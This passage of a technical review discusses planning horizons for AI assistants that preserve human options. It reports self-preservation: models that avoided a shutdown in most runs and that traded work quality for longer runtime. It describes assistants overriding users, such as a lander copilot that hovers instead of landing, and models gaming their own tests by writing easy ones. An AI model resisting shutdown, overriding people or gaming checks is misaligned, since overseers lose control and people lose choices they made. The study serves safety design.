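People often give up options on purpose. In an online discussion of human empowerment as an aim for AI, Stephen Zhao mentions tourists who take a submarine deep into the ocean and protesters who let others tie them to a tree. Myers and colleagues point out that a family with a new child can travel to fewer places on holiday, and that nobody wants an assistant to discourage people from having children for that reason. Du and colleagues also acknowledge the problem, giving the example of a goal inside a tunnel, which a person can reach only by giving up some control.

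Similarly, when empowerment was weighted too heavily in the lunar lander game, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, because a craft in the air has more possible futures than one on the ground.

The horizon affects how easily this happens. Suppose reaching a goal adds G to the assistant's ordinary reward but permanently ends b bits of choice, which the person would otherwise keep at every step. Going for the goal now is worth G, and holding off for ever is worth c_emp × b/(1−γ). The assistant supports the person only if

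$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} < \frac{G}{c_{\text{emp}}\, b}$$

With G = 1, b = 5 and a weight of 0.01, the effective horizon must be shorter than 20 steps, because with a longer one the assistant prefers to wait at every step and the person never reaches the goal. Raising this limit to 200 steps requires cutting the weight to 0.001, which also makes the assistant ten times less willing to accept other losses to protect people's current choices.

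If the person can get in and out of the tunnel in 10 steps, the loss can't exceed 10 × 5 × 0.01 = 0.5 at any discount factor. This is less than G, so the assistant always lets them go. A long horizon therefore causes trouble mainly when people deliberately choose something irreversible, such as having a child, because the assistant opposes that choice using the same calculation that protects them from permanent losses.

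### Do all long-term goals need the same things?

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI alignment, has made the strongest case for long-run empowerment. He argues that more knowledge, health, wealth and influence make almost any long-term goal easier to reach, so plans for very different goals become more alike the further ahead they look. An AI that increased people's long-run empowerment would therefore serve their long-term values without having to learn them, even if those values changed. Cannell adds that the match becomes exact only as the discount factor approaches 1.

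Critics replied that this AI would want people to accumulate resources and never spend them. Cannell agreed that a long horizon favours saving, but argued that most spending converts one kind of option into another. Money spent on an evening with friends, for example, can strengthen social ties. An expensive meal eaten alone at home does less to create new options. Cannell would have the AI learn which short-term pleasures people like, and use empowerment only for the long term.

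Cannell also thought the hovering lander was a poor test because the game is so short. A real craft would run out of fuel, and its pilot would live for years after landing.

A small calculation supports this. Suppose hovering gives the pilot 5 bits of choice for 100 steps and nothing afterwards, while landing gives no choice for 10 steps and then 5 bits forever. An assistant that only adds up discounted bits lands if its effective horizon is longer than about 56 steps. A longer horizon stops the hovering here because landing leads to more options later, but it can't make the assistant favour a meal, since eating brings back no options.

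Cannell suggested that designers could deal with the remaining conflict by matching the AI's discount rate to the human one, but acknowledged that empowerment would then stop being a good stand-in for people's different goals.

Matching also helps less than it seems to. Suppose someone has 6 bits of choice at every step, and buying a meal leaves them with 5 bits from the next step on. Buying it lowers the discounted total by 99 bits at γ = 0.99 and by 9 bits at γ = 0.9. A lower γ shrinks the loss, but at every γ above 0, an AI that counts only options still ranks skipping the meal higher, because it gives no value to enjoying the meal.

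A shorter horizon equally weakens the protection against losses that nobody chose. But matching the AI's discount rate to the person's has one clear advantage, which is that it removes the AI's incentive to change the person's rate to match its own. Cannell concedes that an AI more patient than the person it serves may have that incentive.

### Cutoff dates and paternalism

An AI could instead count a person's empowerment only up to some date. Zhao argues that an early cutoff makes the AI short-sighted, while a late one makes it hoard and stop people from ever spending their money. A fixed period also distorts choices near its end: an AI that counted a person's options for exactly ten years would favour a loan that let them live well until then and bankrupted them the next day.

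A cutoff tied to a calendar date makes the AI more short-sighted as that date approaches. If the cutoff moves forward with time, the AI may put off a good action forever, like the agent in an earlier example that never collected its growing reward. Zhao suspects the cutoff would have to adapt to the situation, and expects this to be hard to build. Discounting avoids a sudden cutoff by gradually reducing the weight of later options, but the designer still has to decide how fast the weight falls.

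The question of paternalism remains whatever date or discount factor is chosen. Zhao's clearest example is a person who wants to die. Death leaves a person with no options, so an AI that maximized only their empowerment would always try to prevent it. Cannell thinks this is right, arguing that nearly everyone in that position would rather be free of their suffering and live. Others in the discussion noted that euthanasia is legal in several countries and defended it in some circumstances. People can reasonably disagree about this, but an AI that counted only options would impose one answer on everyone.

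### Helping one person at another's expense

The studies described so far involved an assistant and one person. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) added a bystander in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (first posted as *When Empowerment Disempowers*). They generated 400 small grids, each with a user, a bystander and an assistant that learned to help the user. One kind of assistant maximized the user's empowerment, and another inferred the user's goal and helped them reach it.

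The table gives the share of grids in which the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

| What the assistant can do | Maximizes the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

An assistant that inferred the user's goal and pursued it directly did at least as much harm as one that pursued the user's empowerment, and far more when the assistants could freeze the bystander for three steps. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference. The empowerment assistant estimated the user's empowerment by simulating a bystander who moved at random, so it already allowed for those movements.

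Some of these results are hard to interpret because the percentages compare the assistant with a random one, and so combine harm it caused with help it failed to give. In one grid, a box trapped the bystander in a corner from the start, and the assistant never moved it. This counts as disempowerment because a random assistant would sometimes have freed the bystander by luck, even though the bystander was no worse off than with an assistant that did nothing.

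Yang and colleagues measured empowerment three steps ahead, with γ = 0.99 and episodes of 50 steps, and did not vary these settings. A three-step horizon misses many long-run losses. For example, a barrier four steps away doesn't lower the bystander's score until they walk towards it.

With a longer look-ahead, evaluators would see such losses, but the assistant would still have no reason to avoid them because its objective leaves out the bystander. The team also tried adding the bystander's empowerment to the objective with equal weight. Of 106 grids in which the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, this raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. Users also reached their goals less often. As Myers and colleagues had warned, developers have to decide whose empowerment to increase, and they can't do this by choosing a discount factor.

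### Which problems a longer horizon can fix

Some of these failures come from looking too few steps ahead. With a longer horizon, a helper doesn't block a dead end that people can back out of, and a copilot lands if landing leads to more options later. A coding assistant would also have a reason to treat a permanent deletion differently from the choice of a variable name, if it could predict the consequences.

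Other failures come from what the objective leaves out. It assigns no value to enjoying a meal or raising a child, or to bystanders' choices unless a designer adds them. Lengthening the horizon does not fill these gaps, and it increases the penalty for permanent commitments. The assistant becomes less obstructive with a shorter horizon, but only because the objective then gives less weight to every permanent loss, including those that people never agreed to.

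A designer whose assistant protects options too strongly should therefore first check whether those options would return after being lost. If they would, the horizon is probably too short. If they wouldn't, and the person has chosen to give them up, the objective needs a separate term for what the person gains. The designer can then keep the long horizon for losses that nobody chose.

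## Model error, shutdown and asking first: how short a horizon should be

A long horizon helps an agent avoid permanent losses. However, an agent with a poor model of the world often does better by planning only a few steps ahead, and a patient agent has more to gain from avoiding shutdown. A shorter horizon eases both problems, but the agent then ignores any losses beyond that horizon. If the agent asks a person before each irreversible step, the person's foresight can sometimes make up for this.

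### Planning with a poor model

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, distinguish two discount factors. The evaluation factor is part of the problem and determines how well the agent has done. The planning factor is a setting the agent uses to choose its actions. An agent with a perfect model of its world would do best by making the two equal. But most agents estimate their models from limited data, and a smaller planning factor can then produce better results, even as judged by the larger evaluation factor.

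The reason is overfitting. At a planning factor of 0, the agent takes the action with the highest immediate reward, so errors in its model of what happens next can't affect its choice. As the factor rises, more policies become optimal under some possible model. A world with 10 states and 2 actions has 1,024 policies. If the rewards are known and there are no ties, only one of these can be optimal at a factor of 0, but at least 256 can be optimal at some factor below 1. When more policies can be optimal, the agent is more likely to pick one that looks good only because of chance patterns in its data.

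Jiang and colleagues proved an upper limit on how much value the agent loses. Let H be the effective horizon of the planning factor and H_eval that of the evaluation factor. Their limit can then be written as

$$R_{\max}\,(H_{\text{eval}} - H) \;+\; 2R_{\max}\,H^2\,\varepsilon_n$$

where R_max is the largest possible reward and ε_n measures the error in the model. The first term is the cost of looking less far ahead, and the second is the cost of trusting a bad model. With n observations of each action in each state, ε_n shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. If we ignore its dependence on the number of policies, the limit is lowest at H = 1/(4ε_n), so planning twice as far ahead takes four times as much data.

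They tested this in 1,000 random worlds of that size, with an evaluation factor of 0.99. The agents built their models from 5 to 50 records of random behaviour, each 10 steps long. The best planning factor averaged between 0.4 and 0.65, an effective horizon of less than three steps, and it rose with the amount of data. *POMRL* (2022) found that accurate prior knowledge has the same effect as more data.

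These worlds are a poor guide to permanent losses. Each action could lead to any of five states, so an agent could never get stuck in fewer than half of a world's states, and it could usually recover from a mistake.

Suppose instead that an action gains 1 now but has a 5% chance of causing a loss of 1 at every later step. At an evaluation factor of 0.99, the expected loss is 0.05 × 99 = 4.95, so the agent should not take the action. The agent has records of ten similar actions and estimates the risk from the share that went wrong. With a planning factor of 0.99, it wrongly takes the action when the records contain no accident, which happens about 60% of the time. With a planning factor of 0.9, it also takes the action when the records contain one accident, which raises the error rate to 91%.

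Jiang and colleagues suggest choosing the planning factor by testing candidates on data held back from the model. This worked well in their experiments, but the test can't account for a kind of permanent loss that is absent from the held-back data.

A designer can also vary the planning horizon from state to state. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) shortens it where the model's accumulated errors are large, which made learning more efficient. *On shallow planning under partial observability* (2024) notes that a handful of states can be enough to require a very high discount factor. An option-preserving agent could therefore plan only a few steps ahead for ordinary actions and much further ahead before the few it can't undo. If its model is poor there, planning further ahead won't help much, and the agent needs information from someone else.

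### Patience and the off switch

Thornley (2024) proved in *The Shutdown Problem* that, under certain conditions, agents patient enough to be useful will make sacrifices now to influence whether someone presses their shutdown button later. More patient agents will sacrifice more.

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 per step while it is running and expects someone to switch it off in 10 steps. Preventing the shutdown is worth γ¹⁰/(1−γ) to the agent, which is about 3.5 at γ = 0.9, 90 at 0.99 and 990 at 0.999. An agent that protects people's options has the same incentive if it expects those options to shrink once it is off. Even if it expects its absence to reduce people's options by only 0.01 bits per step, preventing shutdown is worth 9.9 bits at γ = 0.999.

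In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that such theorems do not show that agents would resist shutdown when the stakes are catastrophic. A request to shut down is evidence that carrying on would be harmful, and an agent that cares about people's preferences would take it into account. Thorstad also examines Krakovna and Kramar's theorem that, at a high enough γ, swapping the reward for being off with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to can turn the agent against shutdown. This makes resistance likely only if training leaves the original and swapped rewards equally probable, which Thorstad considers implausible because trained models generalize from similar situations. These are good reasons to doubt that patience alone makes an agent resist, but patience still adds to the incentive for an agent that already prefers to keep running.

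A short horizon doesn't remove the incentive to avoid shutdown. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 language models a series of maths problems, then warned them that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Three models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Finishing a few maths problems takes little foresight, so an agent with a horizon of only a few steps could have the same incentive. Resistance disappeared when a DeepMind team told three leading models exactly how to shut themselves down, which suggests that unclear instructions were an important cause. *ShutdownMod* (2026) describes a way to run more such tests by inserting a shutdown request into recordings of agents at work.

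### Two ways to limit the incentive

One proposal lets an agent stay patient about its task without preferring a longer or shorter run. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, train agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is everything that happens up to shutdown. The agent reliably picks the better of two 8-step trajectories, but chooses at random between a 4-step and an 8-step one. They argue that a capable agent trained this way would not use resources to change when it shuts down. It could still use an ordinary discount factor to compare trajectories of equal length.

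To train this behaviour, they run the agent many times in the same small grid and multiply its reward by

$$\lambda^{\,N - (i-1)/k}$$

Here i is the number of the current run, k is the number of possible lengths, N is how many earlier runs had the length the agent has just chosen, and λ is between 0 and 1. Suppose λ = 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the long one in each of the first four runs. In the fifth run, the multiplier is 0.81 for the long length and 1.23 for the short one. The agent can't tell the runs apart, so it can't alternate between lengths, and its best policy is to choose each one half the time.

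In the experiments, agents collected coins and could press a button to delay shutdown. Agents with an ordinary reward pressed it almost every time, while agents with the new reward pressed it about half of the time. On average, the new agents collected 90% of the coins available in the time they had chosen, compared with 94% for the ordinary ones.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the method to neural networks and language models. They later found that the order of the answer options had affected some results, and reran the tests for an October 2026 update, *Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice*. In one test, a model could accept lower-quality work in return for a better chance of running longer. Four models did this 5 to 20 percentage points less often after the new training than after ordinary training, but they still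 did it in 66% to 93% of answers.

Thorstad objects that the method sacrifices performance. An agent would still choose the short run half the time even if running three more steps would let it collect a thousand extra coins. The coin score doesn't reflect this loss because it compares the agent only with others that run for the same length of time. The method also covers only how long the agent runs, so the designer still has to decide how much weight to give people's options after the agent shuts down.

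A second proposal trains the agent over a short horizon but relies on an overseer who looks further ahead. In 2025 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval*, or MONA. Each action's reward depends on its immediate result and on the overseer's judgement of where it is likely to lead. Later outcomes don't affect that reward, so the agent doesn't learn multi-step schemes that the overseer would not approve.

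In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training rewarded both steps for the final result, which taught the model to write tests that were too easy. MONA avoided this because the overseer judged the tests separately.

With MONA, protection against permanent losses depends on the overseer's foresight. In the earlier example, a step gains 1 and has a 5% chance of causing a permanent loss. If the overseer uses γ = 0.99 and knows the risk, the overseer subtracts 4.95, and the agent avoids the step. If the overseer instead believes the risk is only 1%, the overseer subtracts 0.99, and the agent takes the step.

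### Costs that fall after the agent stops

*Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that must stop when a budget runs out. The agent's objective counts losses only up to the remaining budget, but the person it works for may have to bear any losses beyond that.

Their example is an assistant whose budget is the user's satisfaction. If that runs out, the user ends the conversation. Suppose the assistant has 10 points left and one more reply to give.

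| Reply | Possible results | Average for the user | Average the assistant counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | +1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | +10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Very detailed answer | +10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

The moderate answer is best for the user, but the assistant gives the very detailed one because it counts the loss of 100 as a loss of 10. Raising the penalty from 100 to 1,000 doesn't change its choice. The designer would have to make a safe reply more attractive, for instance by raising the reward for asking from 1 to more than 9.

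A longer horizon makes the assistant more careful when its budget is low, because it would lose more future rewards if the conversation ended. In one set of calculations, it stopped choosing the risky reply once the horizon reached a length somewhere between 100 and 200 rounds. But this protects the user only indirectly. As the last round approaches, the assistant has fewer future rewards to lose, and if its budget is low, it starts taking risks again. An agent on a fixed-term job could do the same in its final days, even if it was patient at the start.

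One remedy is to penalize the agent for the whole loss as soon as it happens. If people discount by 0.999 per step, a permanent loss of 1 per step equals a loss of 1,000 today. Even an agent that looks only one step ahead would then have a strong reason to avoid it. The penalty has to apply in full even when it exceeds the agent's budget, and someone has to recognize at the time that the loss is permanent.

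### What an agent gains by asking

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed the value of asking in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). An agent is considering an action worth U to a person, but only the person knows U. The agent can act, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and let the person decide. A rational person allows the action only if U is positive, so the gain from deferring is

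$$E[\max(U,0)] - \max(E[U],\,0)$$

This value is never negative. It has the same form as quasi-option value, but here asking uses no resources and causes no delay, so a positive value is enough reason to ask.

Suppose the agent believes that an action has a 90% chance of being worth 4 and a 10% chance of being worth −20. Acting is worth 1.6 on average and asking is worth 3.6. The difference of 2 is the expected loss that the person would prevent.

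The result also depends on the person's judgement. If the person gives the wrong answer with probability m, asking is worth 3.6 − 5.6m, which is better than acting without asking only if m is below about 36%. If the agent becomes 99% sure that the action is good, this limit falls to about 5%. An overconfident agent will therefore stop asking a fallible person who could have caught its mistake. Requesting more than one confirmation can make the answers more reliable, but it takes more time and effort.

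Thornley and colleagues raise the more basic objection that the agent must already have the goal of doing what is best for the person. An agent with a different goal would not treat the person's answer as information about what to do.

The agent's horizon also affects whether it asks a person before acting. Suppose a person can tell in advance whether the earlier step, which has a 5% chance of causing a permanent loss, will cause it. Asking lowers the agent's objective value by 0.5.

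| γ | Value of acting | Value of asking, before the cost | Gain from asking, before the cost | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | Acts |
| 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.40 | Acts |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.90 | Asks |
| 0.99 | −3.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | Asks |

Asking therefore can't replace a long horizon if a short-sighted agent decides when to ask. A designer can avoid this by requiring the agent to ask before any step that may be irreversible, whatever the agent calculates.

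*Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compared agents that place extra value on information with agents that plan only for reward, in tasks where agents could make observations before acting. At γ = 0.99, the agents that valued information succeeded more often, by 7 percentage points on a diagnosis task and 22 on a task of choosing between uncertain rewards. At γ = 0.9 this advantage disappeared, because the horizon was too short to include all the observations they needed.

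### Learning when to ask

An agent that asks about everything is of little use, so it has to learn when it can act alone. Most learning algorithms work by trying everything, which is dangerous when some mistakes are permanent. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), Benjamin Plaut and colleagues studied an agent that can instead ask a mentor what to do. Its score is the chance of getting through every round without a catastrophe, so even small risks add up.

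Their first result is that, in general, an agent must either keep asking the mentor at a steady rate forever or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The second result also assumes that what the agent learns in one situation carries over to similar ones, and that the mentor follows a rule simple enough for an agent to learn from examples if mistakes did no lasting harm. Under these assumptions, they give an algorithm for which both the share of rounds spent asking and the agent's shortfall compared with the mentor approach zero as the number of rounds grows. The agent asks when its situation is too unlike those it has asked about before.

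*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut et al., 2025) extends this to agents that aim for high reward in worlds where actions can have permanent effects. Under similar assumptions, the total reward lost compared with the mentor and the number of questions both grow more slowly than the number of steps, T. For example, if the number of questions grew as T^(3/4), the agent would ask 1,000 questions in its first 10,000 steps (10%) and a million in its first 100 million (1%).

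These results measure total performance over T steps. They need no discount factor because the mentor's answers reflect whatever long-term consequences the mentor considers, so the agent can avoid permanent mistakes without predicting their effects.

The number of questions could still be impractical. Suppose an agent divides the range of each feature that matters into tenths and needs one example for every combination. Three features require up to 1,000 examples, and ten require up to 10 billion. The similarity assumption can also fail. Two commands to delete a file may look almost identical, although one removes a copy and the other removes the only original.

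### When asking can replace a long horizon

An agent can safely use a short horizon if it reliably notices when a step might be irreversible and must first ask someone who can foresee the loss. A short horizon would probably suit a software agent that might delete a database, because the agent can recognize the command and an engineer can check for backups. The engineer then provides the foresight that would otherwise require a high γ.

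Asking doesn't help when nobody can yet foresee the loss. In the 1930s an engineer would have had good reason to approve chlorofluorocarbons for refrigerators, since they replaced gases that were toxic or flammable. Chemists first warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons could destroy ozone, and the ozone layer is taking decades to recover. An agent that asked the best experts of the 1930s before using these chemicals would have gone ahead. The theorems of Plaut and colleagues don't cover this case, because they only guarantee that the agent does almost as well as its mentor.

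A long horizon can still help here, but only if the agent allows for losses that its model doesn't contain. Suppose a designer assigns every irreversible action a 0.1% chance of causing an unforeseen permanent loss of 1 per time step. At γ = 0.99, this adds an expected loss of about 0.1 to each such action, which most useful actions would easily outweigh. At γ = 0.9999, the expected loss is about 10, so the agent would require a much larger gain before doing something irreversible, even when everyone it asked saw no danger. The designer has to estimate that 0.1% without knowing what might go wrong, and doubling the estimate doubles the gain the agent requires.

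## An objective for long-term human power, 2025 and 2026

Because asking people can't prevent a loss that nobody foresees, the agent's own objective also has to give weight to people's long-run options. Heitzig and Potham (2025) proposed such an objective for any number of people in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. They rebuilt it from axioms in 2026. The objective starts from one person's chance of attaining one goal and ends with a rule for how an AI system, which they call the robot, should act.

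### From one goal to one person's power

A goal is a set of states of the world, such as all the states in which a certain door is open. The robot doesn't guess which goal a person has. It works from a list of possible goals and a model of how the person would pursue each one, mistakes included. The person's *capability* for goal g is 1 if the present state already satisfies g. If it doesn't, and the world has not reached a final state, the capability is

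$$C_h(s,g) = \gamma_h\, E\left[C_h(s',g)\right]$$

where s′ is the next state. This is the chance of attaining the goal, multiplied by γ_h for each step of delay. Individual power adds up the capabilities:

$$I_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_g C_h(s,g)^{\zeta}$$

The exponent ζ is above 1, which favours goals the person can attain reliably. With the recommended value of 2, a choice between two certain outcomes is worth 1 bit. A choice between two coin tosses with four possible results is worth 0 bits, because each result has a capability of one half and contributes a quarter.

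ζ also shortens the horizon, which is easy to miss. At γ_h = 0.99 and ζ = 2, a goal that is certain but 50 steps away adds only 0.37 to the sum, not 0.61. The goals are in effect discounted at 0.99², so the effective horizon is about 50 steps instead of 100.

One reason to count goals is that empowerment, which measures control in bits, includes control that serves no goal. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives the example of a robot that can connect a person's controls either to seven switches that no goal depends on or to four outcomes the person might want. Over three steps, the person has 9 bits of empowerment with the switches and 3.7 bits with the outcomes, so a robot that maximized empowerment would choose the switches.

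The definition of capability counts a goal as attained if a person reaches it once, however briefly, which is a problem for preserving lasting options. A town that can have a healthy wetland for a day scores as well on that goal today as a town that can keep one for a century. The two towns differ only in their power at later dates, so protecting the wetland depends entirely on how much weight those dates get. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues let goals refer to a sequence of states, which allows a goal such as keeping the wetland. But their sequences last a fixed number of steps, and they point out that goals without an end date fall outside their method. They can set γ_h to 1, since a finite sequence needs no discounting, but the designer then has to choose its length.

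### Adding up people, time and uncertainty

An assistant that empowers one person can disempower another, as Yang and colleagues found, so the next step combines everyone's power:

$$P(s) = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}$$

People with little power dominate this sum. With ξ = 1, if one person drops from 1 bit of power to 0, no gain to one other person who starts at 1 bit can make up for it. But if two others each go from 1 bit to more than 2 bits, the robot accepts the first person's loss. In general, the objective protects a person's last bit against any gains to as many as 2^ξ − 1 others who start with 1 bit each, so protecting it against gains to a million people would take a ξ of about 20.

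The robot then combines power over all future steps and over everything that might happen:

$$D = \sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma_r^k\, 2^{-\eta P(s_{t+k})}, \qquad L(s_t) = -\log_2 E\left[D^{\rho}\right]$$

The total D measures disempowerment, so the robot tries to keep it low. It is easiest to understand when there is one person and ξ and ρ are both 1. Each step then adds 1/n^η to D, before discounting, where n is the number of goals the person can attain for certain. With η = 1, a step adds 1 if the person can attain only one goal (no choice), 0.5 if they can attain two (1 bit) and 0.25 if they can attain four (2 bits).

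Finally, the robot chooses each action with a probability proportional to

$$\left(E\left[2^{-L(s')}\right]\right)^{-\beta_r}$$

This is soft maximization. Better actions are more likely, but no action is ruled out unless β_r is infinite.

| Parameter | Effect of a larger value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| γ_h | Slow goals count for more | Between 0 and 1 |
| ζ | Reliable goals count for more | Above 1, with 2 recommended |
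| ξ | The least powerful people get more protection | Above 0 |
| γ_r | Power at later dates counts for more | Between 0 and 1 |
| η | Periods with little power count for more | Above 0 |
| ρ | The robot avoids uncertain outcomes more strongly | Above 0 |
| β_r | The robot picks the best-scoring action more consistently | Above 0 |

Suppose a person has an equal chance of having 2 bits for ever or 0 bits for ever, which averages 1 bit. Because the outcome is uncertain, the robot values this gamble at less than the average. With η = ρ = 1, it treats the gamble as equivalent to a certain 0.68 bits, and raising ρ to 2 lowers this to 0.46 bits.

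Another advantage of ρ = 1 is that only this value lets the robot compute L one step at a time, from the present term and the value of the next state. With any other ρ, a person's earlier disempowerment affects how the robot ranks later gambles when it plans ahead, but drops out of the formula once it is in the past. The robot may then abandon its plan, like the agent that meant to keep its wetland and later drained it.

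### What the axioms settle about the horizon

Two axioms imply discounting. One requires a person's capability for a goal they have not yet reached to be below 1, on the grounds that goals can become irrelevant over time, so γ_h must be less than 1. The other, Impatience, requires that moving power to an earlier date always improves the total, so γ_r must also be less than 1.

Neither axiom determines the size of the discount. A γ_r of 0.5 satisfies Impatience, and so does 0.999999. A further axiom makes the discount factor for dates constant. It holds that adding the same initial period to the start of two futures never changes which is better. The constant factor for goals has weaker support, because the axioms allow other ways of reducing capability with delay. Heitzig and Potham say they chose the simplest for pragmatic reasons.

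Impatience is a value judgement about dates, and Ramsey would have objected to it. It isn't needed to keep the total finite, because the 2026 paper assumes a world that ends after finitely many steps. A designer who wants to discount only for the risk of human extinction can still satisfy the axiom, since any positive risk makes γ_r less than 1.

An appendix suggests one way to set the discount rate. The robot could add up each person's power over their lifetime before comparing people, using a discount factor based on that person's life expectancy. For someone expected to live another 40 years, the factor would be about 0.975 a year. This seems reasonable for one person's options, but it doesn't provide a rate for options that matter mainly to people born later.

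Another appendix formula uses long-term power as a constraint on some other task. The robot may act only if it expects long-term power to be at least as high as it would be if today's level lasted forever. The constraint still needs a value for γ_r, because a short-sighted robot can satisfy it by giving people more power briefly and less afterwards.

The designer also has to decide what happens when the model ends. Every step adds to the total disempowerment, so a future that stops adds nothing more. With η = 1 and γ_r = 0.99, a person who keeps 1 bit forever produces a total of 50. If the person drops to 0 bits and the model ends there, the total is 1, so the robot prefers the second outcome. The designer therefore has to represent a catastrophe as a state that continues forever with no power in it. A person who dies also has to stay in the sum over people, because removing anyone raises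 P.

### The two paths, with an aversion to uneven power

The parameter η sets how strongly the objective penalizes uneven power over time. The axioms would also allow a plain discounted sum of bits, but Heitzig and Potham chose a positive η because they want the robot to even out power between dates.

In the two-path example, path A gives a person 2 bits for three steps and 0 bits ever after, while path B gives 1 bit for ever. With one person and ξ = ρ = 1, the discounted totals of disempowerment, multiplied by 1 − γ_r, are

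$$A:\; 4^{-\eta}(1-\gamma_r^3) + \gamma_r^3, \qquad B:\; 2^{-\eta}$$

A lower total is better, so a robot that always takes the best action takes path A only when

$$\gamma_r^3 < \frac{1}{1+2^{\eta}}$$

For a plain sum of bits, the lower limit on γ_r is 0.794. It falls to 0.693 at η = 1 and to 0.585 at η = 2, so a robot that discounts the future more steeply will still protect the person's last bit.

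η also limits how far a rich present can outweigh a poor future. When path A offered 10 bits instead of 2, a plain sum accepted the permanent loss at any effective horizon up to 29 steps. With η = 1 that horizon stays below 4.9 steps, however many options path A offers, because unlimited choice can only reduce the total for those three steps to zero.

The protection is much weaker when the loss is further away. The table gives the effective horizons at which the robot's choice changes. In its last column, a person gives up all choice for three steps and then has 2 bits forever, instead of 1 bit throughout.

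| η | Accepts path A below | Accepts path A below, if the rich period lasts 300 steps | Accepts a three-step sacrifice above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum of bits | 4.8 | 433 | 4.8 |
| 1 | 3.3 | 274 | 7.9 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 187 | 14.0 |

If the rich period lasts 100 steps and γ_r is 0.9, the robot rejects path A only if η is above 15. But at η = 15, as the last column suggests, the robot would also refuse the three-step sacrifice unless its horizon were longer than about 100,000 steps. For example, it would keep a patient from having a short operation under anaesthetic, even if the operation gave them far more choice afterwards.

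η protects whichever period has the least power, so it helps the long run only when that is where power is lowest. A designer can use η to guard against a nearby loss that a slightly short horizon would otherwise accept, but it won't make up for a γ_r that gives the loss almost no weight.

### Does a delayed loss count as much?

Heitzig and Potham go further, arguing that because L is a logarithm, delay subtracts the same constant from every action's score and leaves the robot's relative probabilities unchanged. They conclude that the robot has a reason to avoid disempowering people "also in the far future". If this were true in general, γ_r would hardly matter.

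For ρ = 1, their own recursion shows when it holds:

$$2^{-L(s)} = 2^{-\eta P(s)} + \gamma_r\, E\left[2^{-L(s')}\right]$$

If something multiplies all of people's capabilities by the same factor at every date, both terms on the right change in the same proportion, and so does the total for every action. The ratios between the totals then stay the same, as claimed. But if a loss is only delayed, the robot also adds up the present terms for all the steps before the loss. These terms are equal for both actions, so including them in both totals moves the ratio towards 1.

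Suppose one action leaves a person with 1 bit forever, and another permanently reduces them to 0 bits after n steps. With η = 1, the ratio of the two totals is 1 + γ_r^n. The table gives the probability that the robot takes the harmful action when these are its only choices and β_r = 5, as in the 2025 experiment.

| Steps before the loss | γ_r = 0.9 | γ_r = 0.99 | γ_r = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 3% | 3% |
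| 10 | 18% | 4% | 3% |
| 100 | 50% | 17% | 4% |
| 500 | 50% | 49% | 9% |

The objective still needs a long horizon, even with the logarithm, because a robot with a horizon of 100 steps gives almost no weight to a permanent loss that begins in 500 steps.

Even the 3% in the top row is a problem when a step is irreversible. If the robot faces the same choice 100 times at those odds, it has about a 95% chance of taking the harmful action at least once. Heitzig and Potham sensibly keep β_r finite because their measure probably misses some aspects of power, and a robot that maximized it fully might push those aspects to extremes. They also noticed that a softly maximizing robot will sometimes flip a switch that destroys the world. They suggest planning with a low β_r, so that the robot allows for its own future mistakes, and acting with a higher one. A designer could go further and exclude known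 irreversible actions from the random choice.

### Confirmation before an irreversible act

In one worked case, a person wants the robot to do either A or B, and doing either one ends the game. The person gives the wrong answer with probability ε each time. The robot commits in advance to acting only after k matching orders in a row, meaning one order and k − 1 confirmations. If the orders don't match, the person starts again. The person's capability for either goal is

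$$\frac{\gamma_h^k(1-\epsilon)^k}{1-\gamma_h^k\left(1-(1-\epsilon)^k-\epsilon^k\right)}$$

More confirmations prevent mistakes but take time. At γ_h = 0.99 and an error rate of 10%, the capability is 0.891 with one order, 0.964 with two and 0.958 with three. The robot therefore asks for one confirmation before acting.

The 2025 version of the calculation gave three orders for the same numbers. It discounted the failed rounds but not the successful one, which understated the loss from each extra confirmation.

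The robot in this example is completely impatient (γ_r = 0), so its caution comes only from the discount factor on the person's goals (γ_h). With a 10% error rate, it asks for confirmation only if γ_h is above about 0.936, an effective horizon of 16 steps. Beyond that, each tenfold increase in the horizon adds roughly one more order, with three at 1,000 steps and four at 10,000. If the horizon for human goals were short, the robot would not ask for confirmation even with γ_r close to 1, unless it had some other reason to wait.

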